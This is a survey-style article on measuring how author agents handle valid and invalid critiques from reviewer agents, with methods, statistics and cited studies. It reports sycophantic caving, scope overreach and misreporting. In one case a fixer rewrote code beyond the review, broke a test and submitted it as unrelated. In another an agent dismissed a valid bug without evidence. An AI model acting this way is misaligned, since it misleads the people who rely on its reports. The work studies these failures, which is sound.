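# Scoring contest protocols on both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection of critiques

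## Contest protocols and their two errors

Teams of language-model agents often divide a task between an author, which writes a program, proof or report, and a reviewer, which checks the work and returns critiques. A critique is one claim that something specific in the work is wrong or missing. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a team needs a way to handle disagreements between the two agents. A contest protocol is a set of rules for how an author may dispute a critique instead of complying with it, and how someone settles the dispute.

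A small programming task shows what can go wrong. The author must write a function that takes a year and returns True if it is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years, which must be divisible by 400. So 2000 and 2024 are leap years, and 1900 and 2100 are not. A requirement is one checkable condition that the work must meet, such as "returns False for 1900". Work is correct if it meets every requirement under test and flawed otherwise.

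Suppose the author has written the correct version, and the reviewer objects that 2100 must be a leap year because 4 divides it. The critique is invalid because 4 does divide 2100, but the claim about the function is false. Now suppose the author has written a version that tests only whether 4 divides the year. If the reviewer points out that it wrongly returns True for 1900, the critique is valid. A critique's validity depends on its specific claim, so flawed work can also receive an invalid critique. The flawed version handles 2024 properly, for example, so a complaint about 2024 would be invalid. Critiques and work can therefore combine in four ways.

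### The two errors and their denominators

Wrongful acceptance happens when an author accepts an invalid critique. In the example, the author agrees that 2100 is a leap year and removes the century rule. The function then fails a requirement it used to meet, which is called damage. Wrongful rejection happens when an author refuses a valid critique or doesn't act on it. Given the flawed version of the function, the author might argue that every fourth year is a leap year, or thank the reviewer and resubmit the same code. Neither response produces a repair, meaning a failed requirement that passes after revision.

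Each error rate should be calculated only over the critiques where that error is possible. For example, if a test has 150 valid critiques and 50 invalid ones, and the author accepts 20 of the invalid ones, the wrongful acceptance rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Dividing by all 200 critiques would give 10%, and adding more valid critiques to the test would lower that figure further. The wrongful rejection rate counts only the 150 valid critiques. Two reference strategies give the extreme rates. An ignore-all author rejects every critique, so its wrongful acceptance rate is 0% and its wrongful rejection rate is 100%. An accept-all author has the opposite rates.

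Counting acceptances is easy when the protocol requires an explicit decision. In *PEAR* (2026), a scheme for debate among agents, each agent issues an ACCEPT or REJECT for every critique it receives. Free-form replies have to be interpreted before they can be counted. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) prompts a judge to split a critique into separate demands and label the reply to each one as conceded, answered, partially addressed or dropped. Dropping a valid critique is a wrongful rejection, just as arguing against it is. Partial replies don't clearly fit a two-way count, so an evaluator has to decide how to count them before scoring.

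### Five ways to handle a dispute

The protocols that matter for comparison differ in how much room they give the author and in who has the last word.

- Revise by default: the author receives the review and edits its work. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, used this arrangement as a baseline for coding agents, with one agent writing, another reviewing, and the first editing once.
- A rule to stand firm: the author's instructions tell it to keep its work unless the critique brings new evidence. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested such a rule with simulated users as the critics.
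- A claim record: before reading the critique, the author writes down what it claims about its work and how confident it is. It consults this record when it responds. This is Bui's own method.
- A written rebuttal with a reply: the author answers the critique in writing and the reviewer may respond. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), an author agent rates each alleged weakness of a scientific paper as fully valid, partially valid or invalid and gives its evidence, and the exchange runs for at most three rounds.
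- A third agent that decides: Qiu and Gill describe a system named MARS, in which three reviewers vote separately and a meta-reviewer reads their reviews and the work before it accepts or rejects. The author revises only after a rejection.

A stand-firm rule is easy to implement, but it doesn't specify what counts as new evidence. "4 divides 2100" looks like evidence, and the author has to judge whether it is after seeing the objection. With a claim record, the author makes part of that judgement before the objection arrives.

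In Bui's procedure, the author lists three to ten claims on which the work rests once it is ready for comment. The author gives each claim a probability that it holds and records the supporting evidence, such as a passing test, or states that there is none. The author also notes the options it has ruled out. It then receives the critique along with this private record and instructions for using it. The author works out which claims the critique bears on and leaves the others alone. For a claim at 0.5 or higher, the author keeps the work and asks which case failed if the critique is vague. If the critique is specific, the author checks the reported case and revises only if the check finds an error. For a claim below 0.5, the author fixes the work if the critique is specific, and asks a question if the critique is vague and could fit several weak claims.

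For the leap-year function, the record might contain the claim that century years not divisible by 400 return False, at 0.95 confidence, with a passing test on 1900 as evidence. The objection about 2100 is specific, so the author checks it against the calendar rule and keeps the code. If the code were flawed, the author might have recorded at 0.9 confidence that divisibility by 4 is sufficient. The critique about 1900 is also specific, so the same kind of check exposes the error. Given only a bare "this is wrong", the author would have kept its mistake and asked for a failing case. Recording a claim makes it harder to overturn, whether it is right or wrong. Bui found this problem in financial analysis, where smaller models that started from a wrong calculation held on to it despite a helpful hint and lost accuracy.

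Most of the benefit seems to come from writing the record before reading the objection. In one experiment, Bui gave five Gemini models 15 sound drafts and 5 flawed ones from professional tasks, and a simulated user objected to all of them, wrongly for the sound ones. In 75 trials per group with sound drafts, ordinary agents spoiled 41, agents that wrote the record after reading the objection spoiled 34, and agents that wrote it beforehand spoiled 9. Ordinary agents repaired flawed drafts in 24 of 25 trials and agents with the early record did so in 23 of 25, but 25 trials are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

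Written rebuttals can produce wrongful rejection if the protocol rewards agreement and does not require evidence. In a case Qiu and Gill found, one agent approved a code change, and a second agent, whose job was to criticise the review, raised a concern that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The first agent replied confidently without citing any code, the second gave in, and the final review left out the bug.

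### Why final accuracy hides both errors

Together, the two leap-year cases form a two-item test. Before review, one function is correct and one is flawed, so accuracy is 50%. An author that accepts both the invalid critique and the valid one breaks the correct function and fixes the flawed one, so accuracy is still 50%. An ignore-all author also ends at 50%, as would an author that received no review.

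Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The first term is repair and the second is damage, and Δ can be near zero even when there is a lot of both. Lee put 1,000 multiple-choice science questions to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had a simulated user doubt every answer without giving a reason. With replies limited to 96 tokens (a few sentences), accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The model abandoned 3.6% of its right answers and repaired 21.3% of its wrong ones, which comes to about 31 answers lost and 30 gained. When Lee raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the model abandoned right answers at the same rate but repaired 49.6% of the wrong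 ones, and accuracy rose by 3.9 points. The longer replies increased repair without changing the model's resistance to pressure, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that its resistance had improved.

Reviewer agents raise the same difficulty. Qiu and Gill found that an agent working alone had a 77% pass rate on 105 programming problems, and that adding a reviewer and one round of edits left the rate unchanged. That result is consistent with a reviewer that approved nearly everything, but also with one whose critiques broke as many programs as they fixed.

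### From FlipFlop to SycEval

Research on this question grew out of work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) introduced the FlipFlop test in *Are You Sure?*. A model answers a classification question, and a simulated user replies with one of five challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to disagreement from a user claiming a PhD in linguistics. The model then confirms or changes its answer. Across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell 17%.

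Laban and colleagues' main score was the net change in accuracy, but they also reported how often models changed right and wrong first answers. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. The second figure may overstate how often the model corrected itself, since a model can swap one wrong answer for another. They also recognized that a "stubborn" model that never changes an answer would show no drop in accuracy. Because all ten models they tested lost accuracy, such a model would have scored best. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a later survey of such tests, notes that the design also lacks a condition without pressure. Some answers might have changed if the models had been asked again in neutral terms.

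In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) had simulated users rebut answers to mathematical and medical questions. They called a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy (14.66%) and a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy (43.52%). Separating the two was an advance, because three quarters of what the combined rate counted as sycophancy had improved the answer. However, both percentages are shares of all 15,345 scored responses, so 14.66% greatly understates how often the models abandoned right answers. If 43.52% of responses went from wrong to right, at most 56.48% can have started out right, so the models must have abandoned at least 26% of their right answers.

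In later work, *FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval still counts warranted corrections in its overall sycophancy rate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through the stages of model training but focuses on the regressive rate alone, so it still tracks only one error. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) challenges each agent both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. Bui and Lee also report results for both cases, and Bui averages the two success rates into a single score, balanced accuracy.

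The vocabulary has never settled, and the denominators differ along with the names.

| Source | Nearest term for wrongful acceptance | Nearest term for wrongful rejection | What the rates are taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Flip of a correct answer | Stubbornness | Right and wrong first answers, separately |
| Fanous and colleagues | Regressive sycophancy | No term | All scored responses |
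| Bui | False reversal | Missed correction | Met requirements under mistaken criticism; failed requirements under valid feedback |
| Lee | Caving | No term; the complement of the correction rate | Right and wrong first answers, separately |

These terms are closely related but not synonymous. Bui scores whether a requirement passes afterwards, so an author that accepts an invalid critique but makes a harmless edit commits wrongful acceptance without a false reversal.

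### Simulated users and reviewer agents

Much of the evidence above concerns simulated users and should be applied to reviewer agents with care. A user has the authority to change the requirements, which a reviewer normally lacks. If a user wants a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, the model should comply. A model that serves users therefore has some reason to treat a complaint as an instruction. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the critic's identity for this sort of reason, putting an agent in an audit role under pressure from a partner, a peer, an external reviewer or the client's finance chief. Simulated users also tend to be vague. Bui acknowledges that the simulated users' mistaken criticism was usually a brief objection with no failing case, whereas a reviewer's critique should name something that the author can check.

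An argument's position in the conversation also matters. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models accepted a counterargument more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when they saw both answers together. An author under review is in something like the follow-up position, whereas a third agent judging the dispute reads both sides at once. Acceptance rates measured on authors may therefore overstate how readily such a judge would accept a critique.

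It is less clear how much the form of the challenge matters. In FlipFlop, average accuracy fell by 7.2 to 22.9 points, depending on the challenger's wording. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which used newer models and a different design, found that the pressure tactic explained a negligible share of the variation in yielding, and that the task explained far more than the model family. Much of the yielding in that study reflected the models' inability to verify the user's claim. If that holds generally, results from trivia questions may be a poor guide to how an author responds to critiques of code it can run, whoever the critic is.

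*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two team designs on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using the same model, gpt-oss-120b, for every role. The designs were a pipeline, in which a reviewer sends comments to a solver, and a discussion among three peers who all had to approve the answer. Useful critiques changed the next answer 33.6% of the time in the pipeline and 93.5% of the time in the discussion. When a reviewer wrongly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept that answer in 92% of cases and the discussion in 71%. The pipeline's main failing was ignoring useful critiques, rather than the caving that studies of user pushback would predict. The two designs differ in several respects, including who sees the work and who must approve it, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. Still, the same model had very different error rates under the two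 protocols, which is a good reason not to treat a caving rate measured with simulated users as a fixed property of the model.

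## Crossing valid and invalid critiques with correct and flawed work

To measure both error rates, an evaluator needs valid and invalid critiques. A two-by-two design pairs both kinds with correct work and with flawed work. An easier design pairs correct work only with false objections and flawed work only with accurate ones, but this makes a critique valid exactly when the work is flawed. An author that can tell whether its work is right can then correctly accept or reject the critique without assessing it.

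| | Invalid critique | Valid critique |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct work** | Refuse the critique and keep the work | Accept the critique, make the change it calls for and leave the rest alone |
| **Flawed work** | Refuse the critique and keep the part it concerns, whether or not the author repairs the real flaw | Accept the critique and repair the flaw |

### Scoring well without reading the critique

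Most tests cover only two of the four combinations, correct work with an invalid critique and flawed work with a valid one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a judge grades the first answer, and a model then writes the simulated user's rebuttal, arguing for an invented wrong answer if the first answer was correct and for the right answer if it was incorrect. Tests with real reviewer agents can have the same limitation. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had reviewers accept or reject solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and counted a rejection as false whenever the final answer was right. A reviewer that rejected a right answer because the solution skipped a necessary step would count as mistaken, even though its critique was valid.

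An author could respond to each critique without reading it, by rechecking its own work and accepting the critique only if it finds the work flawed. If its checks were perfect, its balanced accuracy on a two-cell test would be 100%. On a test with equal numbers in all four cells, it would wrongly refuse every valid critique of correct work and wrongly accept every invalid critique of flawed work. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as that of an ignore-all author.

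Real models can sometimes repair errors after a challenge that gives no reasons. The simulated users in Lee's experiment gave none, so the model must have found the errors it repaired by reasoning again. Lee concludes that an uninformative challenge can work as feedback if the model has room to reason. This ability is useful, but a team could get the same benefit without using a reviewer, by asking the author to check its work.

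Other models respond much less sensibly to a bare challenge. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) used a fixed message to tell chemistry models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of the wrong ones. The experiment also included a neutral request to review the answer. Any test of contest protocols could do the same to find out whether a valid critique leads an author to repair more than a neutral request does.

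### The two missing cells

The flawed leap-year function returns True for both 1900 and 2000, and only the first result is wrong. Suppose the reviewer objects: "2000 is a century year, so True is wrong." The critique is invalid because 400 divides 2000. An author that complies will make the function return False for every century year, which fixes 1900 and breaks 2000.

An evaluator that checked only 1900 would record a successful correction here, and one that counted how many of the two years passed would find no change. The evaluator therefore has to score the requirement the critique addressed and record any other damage or repair separately. A good author would keep True for 2000 and explain that years divisible by 400 are leap years. It might also notice that its code lacks the century rule and add it. The evaluator should count this as a correct refusal with a repair, even though the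 code changed.

One of Bui's coding experiments seems to have unintentionally covered this combination of an invalid critique and flawed work. A simulated reviewer challenged one requirement of a finished patch (a proposed code change), and a hidden test of that requirement determined whether the complaint was valid. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the ordinary author, only 1.9% of patches passed their whole task before review, so most of the invalid complaints must have concerned flawed work. Bui doesn't report these separately from complaints about correct patches, so the experiment gives no error rate for that combination.

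The other missing cell pairs correct work with a valid critique. This can happen when a reviewer notices something that the requirements under test leave out. Suppose the function implements the full Gregorian rule but its test file covers only ordinary years. "No test covers century years" is then a valid critique, and the author should add cases for 1900 and 2000 without changing the function. If the author instead replies that the function handles century years properly, that reply answers a claim the reviewer didn't make and counts as a wrongful rejection.

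*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines validity in a way that allows for such cases. A critic must supply a witness, meaning evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test, and the critique is valid if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. The critic may claim that the answer contains an error, that the question is ambiguous, or that the answer omits steps a verifier needs. A verifier could uphold the last claim even if the answer is correct.

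In software, valid critiques of correct work are probably common. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 tasks from two large open-source repositories in its *Research Update* (2025). The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-generated patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers would not merge many of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. They could request changes for code quality as well as for broken behaviour, so an evaluator that treated every criticism of a passing patch as invalid would mislabel many of their requests.

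### What happened when reviewers criticised passing code

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (April 2026), from the AI company Imbue, reports an experiment on this cell with real reviewer agents. Imbue used SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks, and split the author's role between an implementer, which wrote a patch, and a fixer, which revised it after a reviewer commented. The fixer worked in a fresh session, so it had no memory of writing the code and no earlier position to defend.

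Imbue ran Vet, an open-source review agent, on 15 tasks where the implementer's patch already passed all the tests. Vet raised issues on eight of them. Six were requests for missing tests, and the other two concerned logic errors or possible runtime failures. One task regressed after revision because the fixer changed more than the review had asked for, which Imbue calls overreach. The critiques were largely valid, so the regression didn't come from accepting a false claim.

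In one example from the same pipeline, Claude Opus had correctly fixed a colour-parsing bug in a web browser, and Vet asked for regression tests. The fixer, Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which broke an existing test. Sonnet treated the failure as unrelated and submitted the code.

One regression in eight reviewed tasks is a rate of 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 53%. The experiment shows that valid critiques of passing code can lead to regressions, but eight tasks are too few to estimate the rate with any precision. The "passing" label is also not fully reliable, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

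Imbue also tested whether the amount of detail in a review affects overreach. Over 64 trials on 16 tasks, fixers received either the full comments from Claude Code Review, which ran to more than 6,000 characters, or summaries of under 1,000. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average with the full comments and 19 with the summaries, while Opus changed 11 with the full comments and 9 with the summaries. In one task the reviewer had found a memory leak, a typo and some dead code. Sonnet fixed all three in four lines when given the summary, and the patch still passed 16 of 17 tests. With the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files and the patch passed only 8 tests.

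The averages need some caution. If the trials were split evenly between the four combinations of fixer and format, a single trial accounts for about half of all the lines Sonnet changed under each format. The number of lines changed also doesn't measure errors, since a valid critique may need a large edit. Still, the result suggests that length alone may affect how much the author does, which matters when comparing long critiques with short ones.

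Imbue proposed a softer instruction as a remedy. The original told the fixer to "Fix the issues identified in the review comments." The alternatives told it to act only when confident, or to skip any issue it wasn't confident of fixing safely. All of them reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its catastrophic regressions, while Opus was largely unaffected. But Imbue doesn't report how many valid issues the fixers skipped under the softer wording. One would expect permission to skip issues to increase wrongful rejection, so the improvement may have come with an unmeasured increase in that error. Imbue does suggest that humans look at whatever the fixer skips, but this would catch those issues only if the fixer reports them.

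### When the wording gives the answer away

Filling all four cells doesn't help much if the author can recognise an invalid critique by its style. In many tests the invalid critiques are vague and the valid ones are specific. In one of Bui's coding sessions, the agent had finished a cookie-handling feature, and the simulated user complained that it "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to redo it. The ordinary agent rewrote the code and broke 3 of 153 passing tests. Bui's rule of keeping confident work when an objection is vague is sensible, but on a test where the vague objections are the false ones, an author can score well by following it without checking whether the objections are right. Such a test doesn't measure how the author would handle a critique that is detailed, confident and wrong, which is the kind to worry about from a reviewer agent.

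Bui partly tests this with 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark. Simulated users gave a concrete hint on every question, and half of the hints were mistaken. On four Gemini Flash models, the claim record raised balanced accuracy by 5.7 to 7.4 points over ordinary agents, so its benefit doesn't depend entirely on vague objections. However, a plain rule to stand firm came within 3 points of the claim record on every model. The set also covers only two of the four combinations, because all the mistaken hints challenged correct answers.

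*FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early test, measured "error correction" and "response maintenance" with 591 Chinese-language conversations. Each model received a prewritten response and a user's feedback on it, and GPT-4o scored the model's reply against a checklist. The 27 models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show why the two abilities need separate figures. ERNIE-4.0 scored 62 on correction and 76 on maintenance, while Yi-Lightning scored 70 and 65, yet their averages were less than two points apart.

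FB-Bench used different kinds of feedback in its two scenarios. In the correction cases, where the response was bad, users pointed out errors or gave hints. In the maintenance cases, where the response was good, they offered misinformation or claimed false credentials. Of the nine feedback types, only simple questioning appeared in both scenarios, making up 35% of the correction cases and 30% of the maintenance cases. In the rest, roughly two thirds of the test, a model could have inferred the right response from the type of feedback. Li and colleagues found that hints helped most and that misinformation and fake credentials often misled the models, but they couldn't separate the effect of the feedback's form from the effect of its truth.

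*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies a similar problem in SycEval, which compares rebuttals made after the model's answer with rebuttals made in advance. Among the milder rebuttals, those made afterwards only say that the model is wrong, while those made in advance name a different answer. An apparent effect of timing may therefore be an effect of naming an answer.

### Matching the critiques

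The evaluator can fix this by matching valid and invalid critiques on length, confidence and detail. One way is to write them in pairs from one template, so that each gives a case, its result and an argument that the result is wrong. For the flawed leap-year function, the valid critique might be "1900 returns True but should return False, because 400 does not divide it," and the invalid one might be "2000 returns True but should return False, because 100 divides it." The author has to know or look up the calendar rule to tell them apart.

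Sometimes the same critique can fill all four cells. The correct and the flawed function are each paired with two test files, one with no century years and one that includes 2000. Both functions return True for 2000, so the extra test passes either way. "No test covers century years" is valid for the first file and invalid for the second, whichever function it accompanies. The author has to open the test file to judge the critique, because the wording never changes and the function's correctness is unrelated to whether the critique is valid.

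Matching doesn't require every critique to be detailed. *Challenging the Evaluator* provides a range of forms: a challenger's complete reasoning, a truncated version, a bare answer, and "Are you sure?" An evaluator could write valid and invalid critiques at each level of detail and report the error rates by level. That would show whether a protocol depends on detail, which an average could hide.

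In a matched set, the valid critique should have real evidence, and the invalid one should have evidence that looks just as good until somebody checks it. The rebuttals in *Don't Blame The Preferences* have fabricated support whether they argue for a true answer or a false one. This removes one clue to which rebuttals are right, but an author that checked the evidence for a true answer would find that it was invented. If the author then rejected the rebuttal, the test would count a missed correction, even though the author was right to be careful.

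Matching valid and invalid critiques also makes the test less realistic. If mistaken reviewers really are vaguer than accurate ones, an author would be right to treat vagueness as evidence. A matched set is better for testing whether a protocol helps the author judge the claim itself. To predict error rates in a particular team, an evaluator also needs critiques from the team's own reviewer.

### Giving every protocol the same critiques

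To compare protocols, an evaluator should give an author the same work and the same critique under every protocol. If a protocol requires a claim record, the author writes it from the unchanged work. In a protocol with several rounds, only the first critique can stay the same, because later replies depend on what the author said.

Tanveer used this design to compare reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 problems once each, and three reviewers judged the same solutions. Of the 52 correct answers, Gemini rejected 18 when it reviewed its own work. gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, rejected one, which Gemini had also rejected.

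McNemar's test uses only those 17 answers. The other 35 had the same outcome under both reviewers, so they don't help distinguish them. If the reviewers were equally prone to false rejections, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all 17 falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁷, or about 0.000015. The same calculation works for two contest protocols, with wrongful rejections of valid critiques in place of false rejections of right answers. An evaluator should run it separately for wrongful acceptance.

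Using the same tasks is not enough if the authors write new work each time. In Bui's hidden-test experiment, agents under each method produced their own patches. The share that passed before review ranged from 1.9% to 9.4% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the number of valid bug reports varied too. The ordinary agents left 4 of 24 valid reports (17%) without an edit, and the agents with a full claim record left 10 of 26 (38%). The higher rate of wrongful rejection could come from the difference in patches. It could also be chance, since an unpaired exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

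### How many critiques a comparison needs

Error rates that matter in practice may be well below those, and small differences take a lot of data to detect. Suppose that one protocol leads to wrongful rejection of 4% of valid critiques and another of 8%. If each protocol gets its own set of critiques, the number needed for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

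*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.04 and 0.08, the formula gives about 550 valid critiques per protocol. Comparing wrongful acceptance requires additional, invalid critiques.

Testing both protocols on the same critiques can reduce the number needed, depending on how far the errors overlap. If every critique wrongly rejected under the better protocol is also wrongly rejected under the worse one, about 200 critiques are enough. If the errors are unrelated, the evaluator still needs about 550. Suppose 200 critiques produce 16 wrongful rejections under one protocol and 8 under the other. With complete overlap, the protocols' verdicts differ on 8 critiques, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008. With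 no overlap, they differ on 24, split 16 to 8, and the p-value is 0.15. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of differing verdicts in each direction as well as the two rates.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence too. If an author makes no errors on *n* critiques, the upper 95% limit on its true error rate is roughly 3/*n*. With no errors in 25 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%, and lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 error-free trials. In one of Bui's experiments, agents with a claim record attempted a fix for all 11 valid bug reports that arrived while they were still coding. That is encouraging, but a true failure rate above 20% could produce the same result.

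These numbers apply to each rate an evaluator wants to compare. With 550 valid critiques, an evaluator can detect the difference between 4% and 8% overall, but not within the cell for correct work if only 50 of the critiques are there. Ten critiques of the same patch provide less information than ten critiques of different patches, because an author that misunderstands the patch may get all of them wrong. Bui accounts for this by grouping feedback by task in the statistical tests and keeping repeated runs together. An evaluator with a limited budget will usually learn more from adding a new piece of work than from adding another critique of an old one.

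## Deciding which critiques are valid

Both error rates are accurate only if each critique is labelled correctly. If an evaluator labels an invalid critique as valid, an author's correct refusal to accept it counts as a wrongful rejection. Labels can come from people's responses, known errors, tests, experts or model judges, and each source covers only some kinds of critique.

### Why acceptance can't serve as the label

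The easiest option is to treat accepted critiques as valid and refused ones as invalid. But if the responses come from the author under test, both error rates are zero by definition, so an author who accepts every critique and one who ignores every critique would both score perfectly. When the author is an agent, using records of how human engineers responded avoids this problem, but the scores then measure how closely the agent follows the engineers' habits, including their mistakes.

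DoorDash, a delivery company, built the benchmark DashBench (2026) to evaluate an agent that reviews its engineers' code. Production records show which of the agent's comments engineers accepted. The usual practice is to count accepted comments as true positives and rejected ones as false positives. This omits false negatives, where the agent missed a bug, and true negatives, where the code was clean and the agent rightly made no comment. A test set drawn from such records would have no valid critiques about the kinds of bugs the agent never notices.

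Engineers also accept and reject comments for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. DoorDash mentions urgency, who owns the code, how invasive the fix would be, and whether somebody had already dealt with the issue another way. A comment rejected an hour before a release may still be accurate.

For DashBench, the company compared three sources: the original candidate findings, annotations of those findings by the engineers who wrote the code, and the verdicts of a model judge. Where the sources disagreed, staff examined the evidence by hand, settled the label and used the case to calibrate the judge. The engineers missed valid issues and accepted weak claims, and the judge made mistakes too. This procedure can catch an error only when the sources disagree, so an evaluator who copies it should also check a random sample of the unanimous cases.

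### Planted errors and reference answers

An evaluator can get a label more directly by creating the error. For example, they can delete the century rule from the correct leap-year function and write a critique saying that 1900 wrongly returns True. The critique is valid for the altered function and invalid for the original, so one edit produces a matched pair. However, if a reviewer agent complains about something else in the altered function, the evaluator has no label for that claim. Some edits turn out to be harmless, so the evaluator should confirm that the altered function fails the requirement. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than the ones authors make themselves.

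Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* from errors that developers had really made. They took bugs that users had reported in open-source projects and traced the faulty lines back to the pull request (a code change submitted for review) that introduced them. They rewrote each bug report as a review comment. They dropped bugs that came from more than one pull request and used a model to remove those that a reviewer couldn't reasonably have caught. This left 584 tasks, and a smaller set of 174 that they also checked by hand. The critiques are realistic, but they are all valid, and the same pull requests may contain other defects that nobody has reported.

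Exact reference answers work well for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where they settle whether the final answer is wrong, but they can't settle a claim about a step in the reasoning. A critique can also be only half right when compared with the reference. If the author answers 12, the reviewer says it should be 15, and the reference is 14, the reviewer is right that the answer is wrong but gives an incorrect replacement.

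### Hidden tests

Code allows finer labels because a separate test can check each requirement. Bui's hidden-test experiment, SWE-Pushback-Hidden, uses 110 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks. A simulated reviewer's complaint about a requirement counts as valid if the hidden test for that requirement fails, and mistaken if it passes.

The figures below compare ordinary agents with agents that recorded their claims and confidence, but no supporting evidence, before reading the complaint. A false reversal occurs when the author breaks a passing requirement after a mistaken complaint.

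| Gemini model | False reversals, ordinary | False reversals, with record | Final pass rate, ordinary | Final pass rate, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 3.5 Flash | 17.0% | 4.2% | 28.2% | 38.5% |
| 3.6 Flash | 9.1% | 4.2% | 40.7% | 38.6% |
| 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 24.5% |

On 3.6 Flash, agents with the record had a lower pass rate than ordinary agents, even though they made fewer false reversals. The same number of patches passed in each group, 22 of 54 for ordinary agents and 22 of 57 for agents with the record, so the rates differ only because the totals do. The drop in false reversals seems to come from one case at most. Before review, 15 of the ordinary agents' patches and 19 of the other group's passed, so review added seven passing patches for ordinary agents and three for agents with the record. Agents with the record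 left 2 of 12 valid complaints without an edit, while ordinary agents acted on all 12, which may explain part of that difference.

Much of the gain on two other models came before any complaint was made (7.5 of the 11 points on 3.8 Flash and 5.7 of the 10.3 points on 3.5 Flash).

Another weakness of hidden tests is that they label a complaint by whether the code meets the requirement, regardless of the complaint's reasoning. A complaint that blames the wrong line still counts as valid if the code fails the requirement. A true complaint can also count as mistaken if the test is too narrow. For example, if a function handles 1900 as a special case and the test checks only 1900, the function passes and an accurate complaint about 2100 is labeled mistaken.

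### Tests written from review comments

Most review comments don't come with a test. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests from human reviewers' comments on open-source pull requests. Each test in their benchmark, c-CRAB, had to fail on the code under review and pass on the version in which the author had addressed the comment. A coding agent then had to fix the code from the comment, without seeing the test. Of the 1,313 comments they started with, a model judged 595 specific and checkable enough to use, 481 of those led to a working test, and 234 passed the final step.

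A test that fails before a change and passes afterwards shows that the author made the change, but the change could still be wrong. Suppose a reviewer wrongly says that 2100 is a leap year and the author changes the code to match. A test that expects True for 2100 will fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so the invalid critique will be labeled valid. Tests that only inspect the source code, which make up 82.1% of c-CRAB, seem especially prone to this because they confirm an edit without checking what the program does. The problem matters less for the benchmark's original purpose, which is to find out whether review agents raise the same issues as people.

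The procedure also excludes some valid critiques. If a human author wrongly refused a comment, usually no corrected version exists for the test to pass on. The last step removes comments that the coding agent couldn't act on, and other agents might struggle with the same ones. A protocol could therefore have a lower wrongful rejection rate on c-CRAB's comments than it would in practice.

Two of the researchers checked the tests by comparing 50 samples with the original comments, and their judgements agreed in 84% of cases. The disagreements involved tests that covered only part of a comment or demanded one particular fix.

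A comment can be valid even if no test matches it. Comments from four review agents led the coding agent to pass only 20.1% to 32.1% of the tests, but two annotators read 92 of those agents' comments and judged 77 useful. The review agents mostly raised different issues from the human reviewers.

### Experts and model judges

Experts can label claims that no test covers. For *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 80 software engineers assessed 2,145 comments written by six language models. At least two engineers judged each comment, and a core team of six settled disagreements. The final benchmark has 1,114 comments from the models and 391 from the original human reviews, so the original reviews covered only about a quarter of its issues. An evaluator who repeated this exercise could use the comments that engineers judged false as realistic invalid critiques.

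Scientific peer review provides expert judgements on a larger scale, although the reviewers and authors are people rather than agents. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,900 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Whenever an author said that a reviewer was wrong, a model decided who was right by consulting the meta-review, a summary that weighs the reviews and the discussion. This method found reviewer errors in 75.72% of papers and 36.76% of reviews. Disagreements between reviewers revealed errors in 22.13% of papers and 7.63% of reviews.

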